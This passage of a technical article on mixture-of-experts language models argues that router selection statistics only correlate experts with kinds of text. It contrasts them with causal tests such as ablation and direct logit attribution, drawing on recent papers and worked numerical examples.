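# Causal versus correlational evidence for expert specialization in sparse language models

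## Experts, routers and three claims about specialization

A mixture-of-experts language model has a large set of small networks, called experts, in most of its layers, and it runs only a few of them on each piece of text. This design is now standard for large language models, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) note in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. When researchers record which experts run on which text, they often find lopsided patterns, such as one expert that runs mostly on computer code and another that runs mostly on Arabic. These records show only a correlation between experts and kinds of text. They can't establish that the model stores its knowledge of Arabic in the second expert, which may be true but is a claim about what causes the model's output.

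### From tokens to experts

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all such models, each token has a vector of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward layer then works on each token's vector separately. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer *l* as

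$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where *a* is the output of attention and *m* the output of the feed-forward layer. The running sum *z* is the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns it into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Later layers see only the total, with nothing to mark which component supplied which part.

In an ordinary ("dense") model the feed-forward layer is a single network, and every token passes through it. A mixture-of-experts layer puts many such networks in its place, plus a router that picks among them. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) set out the sparse form of this layer, with up to thousands of experts of which only a handful run. Its output is

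$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the token's vector as it enters the layer, *E_i(x)* is the output of expert *i*, and *S(x)* is the set of experts the router selects for this token. The routing weight *g_i(x)* scales expert *i*'s output before the layer sums the outputs.

The router is usually one matrix. Multiplying it by *x* gives a score for each expert, and under top-k routing only the *k* experts with the highest scores run. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer then returns 0.64 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.24 times the output of expert 2, and experts 3 and 4 never run. (Some models rescale the surviving weights so that they sum to one.)

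Many models add shared experts, which skip the router and run on every token. The usual rationale, according to *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), is that shared experts capture common features and leave the routed ones free to learn specialized ones. That is a design intention, and some developers omit shared experts. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B has 128 experts and no shared ones, and relies on its balancing method to let common abilities form among the routed experts.

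Sparse models vary greatly in size. The model card of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, lists 93 layers, 92 of them with 896 routed experts each, for a total of more than 82,000. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another very large Chinese model. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) reports an experiment on Command A+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) analyzes OLMoE, a small research model.

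| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1 |
| Command A+ | 218 billion | 25 billion | 128 | 8 | 1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion | 1 billion | 64 | 8 | 0 |

### Load balancing

Left to itself, training tends to collapse onto a few favoured experts while the rest stay undertrained. Developers therefore push the router to spread tokens around, commonly by adding a load-balancing loss to the training objective. Wang and colleagues analyse a simple version:

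$$L_{bal} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}(P h_n) - \frac{1}{E}\mathbf{1} \right\rVert^{2}$$

Here *P* is the router matrix, *h_n* is the vector of the *n*-th of *N* tokens, *E* is the number of experts and **1** is a vector of ones. The loss is zero when every expert receives the same average share, 1/*E*. The paper proves that, when router scores are small, a router close to this minimum ignores any direction that all the token vectors share.

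DeepSeek-V4 balances load mainly through a bias for each expert, which training adjusts up or down in steps of 0.001, and adds only a slight balance loss. Kimi K3's router has a similar term. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), it ranks experts by score plus an expert-specific correction bias but computes the routing weights from the scores alone. The bias can therefore get an expert selected without giving its output more weight.

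Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that a small training batch contains text on few subjects. A balancing loss computed on such a batch spreads each subject's tokens across all the experts, so it tends to group unlike inputs in the same expert. An expert's selection pattern, such as its share of Arabic text, therefore reflects the balancing scheme and batch size as well as anything the expert is good at.

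### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

Experimenters test whether an expert matters by changing something in the model and measuring how the output changes. One measure is loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats; a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one twentieth gives 3.0. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing among. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole next-token distribution before a change, *p*, with the distribution after it, *q*, by summing *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it can detect a change that leaves the probability of the correct token, and hence the loss, unchanged.

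A small difference in nats can mean a large change in perplexity. When Salomone and colleagues prevented Command A+ from using 16 experts that it uses disproportionately for Arabic, its loss on Arabic text rose by 1.80 nats, which multiplied perplexity by about six, from 8.2 to 49.

### "This expert handles Arabic"

Lasy and colleagues call the common explanation for the success of these models the Specialisation Hypothesis. It holds that different experts specialise in different parts of the input data or in different types of computation. Receiving a certain part of the data is different from performing a certain computation, but everyday talk about experts often confuses the two. Someone who says "this expert handles Arabic" could be making any of three claims.

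Saying that an expert specializes in Arabic can mean that the router picks it more often for Arabic than for other text. This is routing specialization, and anyone who can log the router's choices can check it.

The claim that an expert specializes in Arabic can be about content, meaning that the vector the expert adds to the residual stream when it runs relates to Arabic. For example, the vector might raise the scores of Arabic words or carry information about Arabic grammar.

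The claim can also be about dependence, the only one of the three that amounts to functional specialization. Dependence means that the model's performance on Arabic relies on something this expert supplies and the other experts do not.

One of the three claims can be true of an expert when another is false. In DeepSeek-V4's first three mixture-of-experts layers, a fixed hash of the token's identity number picks the experts, so selection there reflects no learned preference. One expert may by chance receive far more Arabic tokens than the others. Training may then teach that expert something about Arabic, but the routing is not evidence that it did. An expert can also run on most Arabic text and write something any text would need, such as a correction to the scale of the vector. There can also be content without dependence, where an expert writes something specific to Arabic but the model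 does not need it because several of the experts selected alongside it write much the same thing. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), which assigns written labels to experts, acknowledges that accurate labels are descriptive and do not prove that an expert has a causal effect on the output.

Conversely, a shared expert can have great causal importance without being specialized. It runs on every token, so it has no routing specialization, but removing it might severely damage the model's Arabic and English alike. The damage to Arabic would not make it an Arabic expert in any useful sense.

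### Why selection is a cause, and why that settles little

One objection to treating selection as mere correlation is that selection helps determine the layer's output. The layer sums over selected experts only, so an expert that the router does not select contributes nothing to that token at that layer. If the router selects expert *i*, the output includes the term *g_i(x)E_i(x)*, and deleting that term while leaving the others unchanged changes the output by exactly that amount. Every selected expert with a non-zero output is therefore, in a minimal sense, a cause of the layer's output.

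But the dependence claim is about how well the model handles Arabic, which also depends on later computation. Deleting an expert's term may have little effect on that if the term is tiny, if it points in a direction that later layers hardly use, or if the remaining experts supply enough of the same thing. Engmann and colleagues tested this in OLMoE by deleting the outputs of the highest-weighted selected experts, one layer at a time, on English Wikipedia text. At each of the five layers they tried among the first ten, removing seven of the eight selected experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, or under 9 per cent in perplexity. At the final layer, the same removal raised it by 0.431 nats. So at most of the layers they tested, the model could lose nearly all of its selected experts with little effect on average loss, at least when only one layer was changed at a time.

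Later layers can also compensate for a removed component. When McGrath and colleagues knocked out one attention layer in a dense 7-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer increased its own contribution, partly offsetting the loss. A small effect after removal therefore does not show that an expert contributed nothing in the intact model, so careless tests of dependence can mislead, as can inference from selection.

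### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into a hierarchy of three levels. Association, written P(*y* | *x*), concerns how seeing *x* should change one's belief about *y*. Intervention, written P(*y* | do(*x*)), concerns what happens to *y* if somebody sets *x*. The counterfactual level, written P(*y_x* | *x′*, *y′*), concerns what *y* would have been under *x* in a case where *x′* and *y′* occurred. No amount of information from one level can by itself answer questions from a higher one.

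Selection belongs to the level of association because the statistic compares how often the router picks an expert on Arabic and on other text, without altering the model. This comparison can't establish a causal role on its own, since the router's choice and the model's Arabic output have a common cause. The Arabic input shapes the token's vector, which determines the router's choice and also passes through the residual stream to everything else that produces Arabic output. The expert's activity and the model's good Arabic would therefore be correlated even if the expert's output were a vector of zeros.

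Claims about an expert's content are harder to classify as causal or correlational. Evidence that a label such as "Arabic morphology" predicts when the expert runs is correlational. Translating the expert's output vector into vocabulary scores goes further because it describes the output itself. But it changes nothing in the model, so it doesn't show what would happen without the expert.

Showing that a model depends on an expert requires at least an intervention. "Over Arabic text in general, removing this expert raises the loss" is an interventional claim, and "on this prompt, the model produced the right Arabic word because of this expert" is a counterfactual one. Counterfactual claims about people are hard to test because, as Pearl observes, nobody can re-run a trial on patients who took a drug to see how the same patients would have fared without it. With a network, an experimenter can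 run the same prompt with and without the expert and compare the results. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a network as a deterministic causal model, in which an input and a specified intervention together determine every later value.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, partly because such claims must specify what stays fixed. If an experimenter removes an expert, its slot can stay empty or the next-ranked expert can fill it. These two counterfactuals may give different answers, so the experimenter must choose between them before re-running the model can settle the question.

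Philosophers have also disputed the upper part of the hierarchy. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, and Pearl's reply that a technical difference remains. The dispute does not affect the distinction between association and intervention, and inferring function from routing requires going from the first to the second.

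Researchers often blur these levels in their wording. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. They call this a pilot study, and it scores verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which, like "handles", may be little more than convention in the field.

### What hangs on the answer

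The distinction matters in pruning, the removal of parts of a trained model to make it smaller. Only a few experts run per token, but *Tying the Loop* (2026) notes that all of them have to stay in memory, so removing some saves space. Engmann and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to rank the experts by a statistic such as how often the router selects them, delete the lowest-ranked, and repair the damage with further training. This procedure uses an associational statistic to choose an intervention, the deletion of particular experts.

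People who want to edit one behaviour of a model without changing others need even more, because that behaviour must depend on the expert they alter and the other behaviours must not. Salomone and colleagues point out that modular experts would greatly help interpretability, safety and editing, but that to call experts modular is itself to make a causal claim.

The evidence an auditor needs depends on the task. An alarm for detecting a certain kind of text can use expert selection alone, because it needs only a reliable correlation. Selection is not enough to certify that a model has lost a dangerous ability after someone deletes "the expert for it", because the remaining experts may still supply that ability.

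## What routing statistics show about an expert

Most claims about expert specialization start from a log of the router's choices, which is easy to collect because the model computes those choices anyway. Researchers summarize this log with a few statistics that measure different things, so the same expert can look like a specialist on one and a generalist on another.

### Measuring selection

In this example, a layer has four experts and runs only the top-scoring one on each token. The router distributes 1,000 tokens, 100 of them Arabic, as follows.

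| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic tokens | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Other tokens | 190 | 230 | 240 | 240 | 900 |
| All tokens | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |

Activation frequency is the share of a category's tokens that go to a given expert:

$$f_i(c) = \frac{N_{i,c}}{N_c}$$

Here *N_{i,c}* is the number of tokens of category *c* that expert *i* receives, and *N_c* is the number of tokens in the category. Expert 1 has an activation frequency of 0.6 on Arabic. If the router ignored the input and spread tokens evenly, every expert would have a frequency of *k*/*E*, which is 0.25 here.

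Lift compares that frequency with the expert's frequency on a baseline corpus:

$$\mathrm{lift}_i(c) = \frac{f_i(c)}{f_i} = \frac{p(c \mid i)}{p(c)}$$

For expert 1, the lift is 0.6/0.25, or 2.4. The right-hand form gives the same number, since Arabic makes up 24 per cent of what expert 1 processes and 10 per cent of the corpus. Expert 1 receives most of the Arabic, but about three-quarters of what it processes is not Arabic. Lift also depends on Arabic's share of the corpus. If half the corpus were Arabic and the router behaved the same way, expert 1's lift would fall to about 1.5.

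Mutual information describes a whole layer at once:

$$I(E;C) = \sum_{e}\sum_{c} p(e,c)\,\ln\frac{p(e,c)}{p(e)\,p(c)}$$

The mutual information between a token's category and its expert is zero when the category gives no information about which expert will run. In the example it is 0.034 nats, about a tenth of the 0.325 nats the layer would reach if every expert processed only Arabic or only other text. A layer can therefore contain one expert with a high lift even when routing across the layer depends only weakly on category.

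Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the routing of one category, *P*, lies from the layer's average routing, *Q*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

If the router splits Arabic tokens among four experts in the proportions *P* = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and *Q* is 0.25 for each expert, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between *P* and *Q* is 0.072 nats out of a possible 0.693. Unlike KL divergence, this measure is symmetric and stays finite even when an expert receives no tokens from a category.

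Studies also differ in what they count as selection. Some count only the experts that run. Others average the router's full softmax, which gives some weight to experts that don't run, like the two weighted 0.09 and 0.03 in the previous section's example.

### Domains, words or a standing committee

*OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for domain specialization. It measured how often each expert ran on text from different sources. The model runs 8 of 64 experts on each token, so under even routing each expert would run on 12.5 per cent of tokens. On scientific papers and computer code, many experts ran far more or far less often than that, and one expert in the first layer ran on nearly every token of the scientific papers. Routing was much more even on general web text. In Mixtral-8x7B, an older model that runs 2 of 8 experts, the experts ran close to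 the even share of 25 per cent on every kind of text.

"OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models" infers from routing statistics that the model's experts have little redundant knowledge, since they specialize in different kinds of data. The routing log can't support this inference because it records which experts the router selects, not what knowledge they contain. The paper also treats the fact that few pairs of experts tend to run on the same token as a sign of low redundancy. But two experts that did the same job would also rarely run together if the router alternated between them.

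If an expert's routing frequency on a domain is 0 per cent, removing it cannot affect performance on the text measured. But a frequency of 100 per cent does not establish whether removing the expert would affect performance.

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a different pattern in another model, with no significant specialization for programming languages and some for natural languages and mathematical data. Specialization was strongest for individual tokens, with particular ones going to a few fixed experts, which the paper calls "context-independent specialization". If routing follows individual tokens, a domain pattern may be a by-product of vocabulary. Some of the OLMoE results fit this. One expert in layer 7 receives "sq", "YR" and "GHz" at high rates, and Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that such measurement terms explain why it is active on both scientific papers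 and code.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that domains matter much less than people assume. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain, they averaged the router's full softmax and listed the top *k* experts in every layer. Jaccard similarity, the number of experts on both of two lists divided by the number on either, averaged about 0.87 between domains in all three models. The candidates for each layer's "standing committee" were the experts listed in more than 80 per cent of domains, and Wang, Xu and colleagues kept those with the best trade-off between a high average rank and a consistent one.

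The committees have one to five members. According to the abstract, they consistently capture the majority of routing mass, but the paper's layer-by-layer tables show a majority in only 10 of 26 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 5 of 48 in Qwen3 and none of 16 in OLMoE, where the highest share is 44 per cent. The concentration is still considerable, since even the weakest committee in OLMoE, a single expert, receives 14.5 per cent of the mass, about nine times an even share.

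It is less certain that the committee is the same for all text. By default, the paper records routing at the last token of each question. If the questions all end with the same formatting, as multiple-choice prompts often do, a comparison across domains partly compares one token with itself. The paper repeats the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web text in ten languages and again finds small committees, but their members are mostly different. In 6 of the 14 layers reported for the web text, the web-text and MMLU committees share no experts.

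The paper then describes the committee as an anchor for reasoning and syntax, because words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" repeatedly go to its members. That is another association between words and experts, but the paper also has some causal evidence. Suppressing the committee in any one of the three layers the paper highlights cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share of correct MMLU answers from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent. It also raised the share of questions with no answer from 3 per cent to more than a third, which looks like general damage. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a systematic comparison with suppressing random experts or equally busy ones outside the committee.

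### Why similar tokens reach similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, whose analysis of load balancing appeared in the previous section, trace routing patterns back to the token vectors. Their Proposition 1 bounds how far apart the router's scores for two tokens can be:

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi_r \rVert \,\lVert \Pi_r (h_i - h_j) \rVert \;+\; \lVert P (I-\Pi_r)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

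*P* and *h* are again the router matrix and a token's vector. Π_r keeps only the *r* directions along which token vectors vary most. The proof splits the difference between the two tokens' vectors into a part along those directions and a remainder, multiplies each by *P* and applies the triangle inequality. The first term is the product of how strongly the router responds to the main directions and how far apart the tokens are along them. The second term is small if the main directions hold most of the variation. In that case, two tokens that lie close together must get similar scores, and so mostly the same experts.

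Tokens that differ only in the smaller directions get mostly, but not always, the same experts, because a near tie for the last place can go either way. In one test on 50,000 tokens of mathematical text, keeping only the largest 1,200 of 2,048 directions seldom changed the top-scoring expert, but it changed the sixth-place expert for more than 40 per cent of tokens.

The proposition's bound shows only that similarity of token vectors is sufficient to explain similar expert use, although the paper's abstract calls it "both necessary and sufficient." Two distant tokens get the same scores whenever they differ only in directions that don't affect the router's scores, and the paper's plots for five models show many such pairs.

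The proposition also holds for any matrix *P*, trained or not. Text from different domains has different token vectors, so we should expect almost any linear router to do some sorting by domain. The inequality does not involve the experts' outputs.

Similar vectors need not mean similar subject matter either. The authors passed solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, through three sparse models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 per cent of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by two writers had a Jaccard overlap of about 60 per cent, which means that sets of equal size shared about three-quarters of their members. Solutions to different problems by the same writer overlapped about as much, so the writer affected routing about as much as the problem did.

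A further experiment found that experts a model rarely uses on prompts can be important when it writes answers. It tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. In the deeper layers, the model used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The authors then kept only the 12 busiest experts in each of the last layers, chosen from a single handwritten paragraph, and removed the other 20. On prompts alone, doing this to the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10 per cent, but the loss rose substantially once the text included a model's answer. The authors suspect that the cause is the fixed format in which gpt-oss opens its replies, and they found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, a non-reasoning model. Most benchmark studies of routing, including the one on standing committees,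 log short prompts, so a frequency near 0 per cent in their results does not guarantee that an expert is dispensable.

### Many topics in one expert

Even when an expert favours a domain, that domain may be a small part of what it handles. Lasy and colleagues propose the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, under which each expert specializes in a scattered collection of narrow topics. They contrast it with the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, under which each expert covers one coherent subject. They argue that text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so topics must share experts. Unrelated topics are well suited to sharing because they seldom occur together and interfere little with each other.

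To test this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A feature might respond to cooking ingredients, for example. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, had a language model describe each one in words, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. In the deepest layer tested in each model, an expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. By the researchers' interpretation, an expert with a single coherent domain would have features in only 1 cluster. Drawing 20 features at random from 50 equal clusters would cover about 16.6 on average.

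Both reference points are debatable. A value of 1 is a strict standard for the domain hypothesis, because a subject like medicine would cover several of the 50 clusters. The chance figure assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters would lower it, putting the experts closer to chance than they appear. The experts are probably more coherent than a random grouping, but they are far from having one topic each. According to its automated description, one expert responds both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

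The same paper also reports lift for experts in gpt-oss-20b across 16 sources of text, using about 10 million tokens. A few experts had sharp peaks on code or scientific papers, but most values lay close to 1 in the early, middle and late layers examined. The distribution is flatter than the one from OLMoE, though both the model and the statistic differ.

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models*, which also uses sparse autoencoders to measure specialization, reports that specialization by meaning rises and falls during training and does not keep increasing as the model improves. This suggests that such specialization does not by itself explain model quality.

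### Changing the words and freezing the router

A routing pattern that looks like a response to meaning might be a response to particular words. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, separated the two with a pair of experiments on six models. In one they kept the word and varied its meaning, comparing "carry" in a sentence about camping gear with "carries" in one about sound over water. In the other they kept the sentence and swapped the word for one that was equivalent ("splendid" for "glorious") or different ("notable"). They scored the overlap between the experts used in each pair as

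$$\text{score} = \frac{o/k - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

where *o* is the number of shared experts, *k* the number that run and *N* the total. The correction is needed because two random choices of *k* experts share *k*²/*N* of them on average. A score of 0 means chance overlap and 1 means identical experts.

Overlap was higher when the meaning matched in both experiments and all six models, and the gap was generally widest in the middle layers, so routing can't depend on the word alone. But the effect is small, only a few hundredths on a scale with a maximum of 1. The prompts also asked the model to define the word, which may have made its meaning more prominent than it is in ordinary text.

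Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that everyday and programming uses of the word "apple" shared most experts in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b and fewer in later layers. They attribute the context-independent routing reported in *OpenMoE* to insufficient training.

Another control measures how much of a routing pattern comes from training the router. Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained a small English–German model with 86 million parameters and eight experts per sparse layer. They measured the mutual information between routing and three categories of word: lexical (mainly irregular forms such as "became"), grammatical (regular past tenses and agreeing auxiliaries) and syntactic (such as subordinating conjunctions). They repeated the measurement with a router frozen at its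 starting weights while the rest of the model trained, and with experts picked at random.

| Condition | Mutual information, layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained router | 0.1148 |
| Frozen router | 0.0274 |
| Random choice of experts | 0.0018 |
| Trained router, category labels shuffled | 0.0003 |

The frozen router's choices depend on word category about a quarter as much as the trained router's do, even though the frozen router never learned anything about categories. The geometric account predicts this, because words of the same category come to have similar vectors as the rest of the model trains, and even an arbitrary fixed matrix will send similar vectors to similar experts. A claim about what a router has learned should therefore use a frozen router as the baseline. Comparing with shuffled labels or random routing instead attributes structure to the router that the token vectors already had.

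The trained figure also has weaknesses. The study's 3,000 probes for English subordinating conjunctions include only 21 distinct words, so a router that recognized only those words would also score well. Shuffling the labels doesn't address this, since it breaks the link with words as well as the link with categories. The study sorted irregular and regular English forms by frequency and found the strongest dependence among rare words (0.2261, against 0.0149 among frequent ones), so the most common forms can't account for the whole effect. It acknowledges that it has not fully separated category from word identity, frequency and part of speech.

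Chance in training also affects routing. In one run that mixed the two languages from the start, English routing depended far more on word category than German routing did (0.646 against 0.112). With a different random seed, the order reversed (0.078 against 0.213).

### From "selected for X" to "responsible for X"

The inference from routing to function is seldom written out. In full, it needs something like these steps:

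1. The router selects the expert more often for X than for other text.
2. X itself draws the selection, and not something that merely accompanies X.
3. The expert has learned something particular to X.
4. The model's output on X depends on what the expert adds.
5. Nothing else in the model would supply it if the expert were gone.

Routing statistics can establish that the router selects an expert more often for X. Controls such as word substitution help show that X itself is the reason. Showing that the expert specializes in X also requires evidence about its output and what the rest of the model does with it, which no routing statistic measures.

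Token frequency is the main threat to the claim that the router selects an expert because of X. An expert that the router picks for full stops will have a high lift on any category with short sentences. Lasy and colleagues measured how well a lookup table based only on the current token predicts which experts run. They used F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted. In one middle or late layer of each model, the table scored 0.56 in OLMoE and 0.30 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for sparse autoencoder features. The current token therefore predicts expert selection much better in OLMoE than in gpt-oss-20b, so researchers have to check how serious this confound is in each model.

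Load balancing makes it harder to infer what an expert has learned from the tokens it receives, because it can scatter one subject's tokens across experts and group unlike tokens together. In the four-expert example, some of the 190 non-Arabic tokens that reach expert 1 may be there only to fill its quota of 250. When Gopinath and colleagues halved the weight of the balancing loss, keeping the data and architecture the same, mutual information rose from 0.115 to 0.148. Balancing can therefore hide a division of labour or create the appearance of one, and a flat routing profile is weak evidence that experts are all alike.

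Routing statistics can suggest specialization even when the experts are identical. Some developers build a sparse model by "upcycling" a dense one, in which they copy its feed-forward network into every expert slot, add a new router with random weights and continue training. At first the experts are identical, but the router is a linear map applied to the vectors of a trained model, so by the geometric argument it should already send different kinds of text to different experts. A routing log taken at that point could show an "Arabic expert", even though replacing it with any other expert would change nothing. Further training makes the copies diverge, but the log doesn't measure by how much.

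The underlying trouble is that the causes of selection and the effects of an expert lie on opposite sides of it. Earlier computation fixes the router's scores before the expert runs, which is why, as the previous section noted, an expert could be active on Arabic even if its output were all zeros. Emptying expert 1 in this way would leave its activation frequency and lift, and the layer's mutual information and divergence, exactly as they were. Statistics that come out the same for a trained expert and an empty one can't tell us which of the two we have. (Later layers might route differently, because they see the changed output.)

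A trained router's preferences should carry some information about which experts were useful, because over billions of tokens the router learns to raise an expert's score when doing so lowers the loss. That makes heavily selected experts good candidates for a causal test. But the loss gives this kind of feedback only about experts that ran, and load balancing distorts it. Preferences also form early. Muennighoff and colleagues found that after 1 per cent of OLMoE's pretraining, up to about 60 per cent of the router's top-8 choices already matched its final ones, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. For much of the text, then, the router had settled on its experts with 99 per cent of pretraining still to come.

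Because routing settles early in training, an expert heavily selected for X receives X tokens for most of training, which lends some support to the idea that it has learned about X. Other experts may have learned about X too. For example, in a model that runs eight experts per token, every Arabic token trains eight experts at once.

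## Naming an expert from what it writes

Routing logs don't record an expert's output, but researchers can study it by translating into words the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream. This has produced some vivid descriptions, including one of an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX.

### The logit lens

A model ends by normalizing the residual stream and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, *W_U*, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from inside the model. For an expert's output *v*, it gives

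$$\ell = v\,W_U$$

The expert is said to promote the tokens with the highest values. If an expert runs on "New" and promotes "York", "Zealand" and "Jersey", it probably helps to complete names.

This interpretation assumes that the expert writes in the coordinates that the unembedding matrix reads. Early layers often don't, because later layers still have to process their output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on some dense models. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

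### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution estimates how much of a token's score came from one component. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the score would split neatly among the components if the last normalization were linear. It isn't, because it divides the whole vector *r* by a measure of its size, σ(*r*), which depends on every component at once. The usual remedy is to hold σ(*r*) at its value in the actual run. Expert *i* then contributes to token *t*

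$$A_{i \to t} = \frac{g_i(x)\,E_i(x) \odot \gamma}{\sigma(r)} \cdot W_U[:,t]$$

where γ is a vector of learned scaling factors, ⊙ multiplies element by element and *W_U*[:,*t*] is the token's column. This approximation makes contributions additive, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains. If a token's score is 12 and the expert's contribution is 1.5, the other components account for the remaining 10.5.

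The exact direct effect comes from subtracting the expert's weighted output, *v*, at the end of the model and normalizing again:

$$\mathrm{DE} = \mathrm{LN}(r)\cdot W_U[:,t] - \mathrm{LN}(r-v)\cdot W_U[:,t]$$

An expert's attribution can differ from the effect of subtracting its vector. Suppose the final vector is (6, 8), the normalization divides by the root mean square, 7.07, and a token's score is the first coordinate of the result, 0.85. One expert supplied (3, 0). Its attribution is 3/7.07, or 0.42, but subtracting its vector and normalizing again lowers the score by only 0.35. Another expert supplied (0, 6), so its attribution is zero. Subtracting its vector shrinks the divisor and raises the score to 1.34, which means this expert was lowering the token's score.

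Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, a dense model, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). Attribution missed the exact direct effect by an average of 49 per cent of that effect's typical size. The error fell to zero in a version they had fine-tuned to work without normalization. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that, like the second expert in the example, act largely through the divisor. The error may matter less for ranking components than for measuring them. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), logit-lens results for neurons differed from exact direct effects only in magnitude.

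### From neurons to one-line labels

*The Expert Strikes Back*, by Jeremy Herbst, Stefan Wermter and Jae Hee Lee, uses these tools to describe whole experts. It starts with neurons, the coordinates of a feed-forward network's intermediate vector. The authors took six sparse and six dense models and 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX superscripts and function calls in code. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and trained a classifier to recognize it from only *k* neurons, with *k* between 1 and 64. They then compared the models using each one's best layer and, in sparse models, its best expert.

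Sparse models often did nearly as well with one neuron as with many, while dense models did much worse with one. Sparse models' advantage was larger when they ran a smaller fraction of their experts. The authors conclude that neurons in experts are less polysemantic, meaning they are less likely to respond to several unrelated concepts.

However, the comparison favours sparse models in two ways. The best result for OLMoE comes from a search over about 1.05 million neurons, compared with 0.35 million in the dense OLMo-7B. Each expert's classifier also uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. If the router has already removed most of the counterexamples, a classifier can score well by labelling every token positive. This gives an F1 of 0.95 when 90 per cent of the tokens are positive, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. The paper doesn't describe rebalancing the tokens after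 this filtering, so the neurons' scores may partly reflect the router's sorting.

The paper then moves from neurons to whole experts. The authors ran 2 million tokens of varied text, in snippets of 32 tokens, through OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They scored each snippet *s* by the largest vector that expert *i* added anywhere in it:

$$\mathrm{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$$

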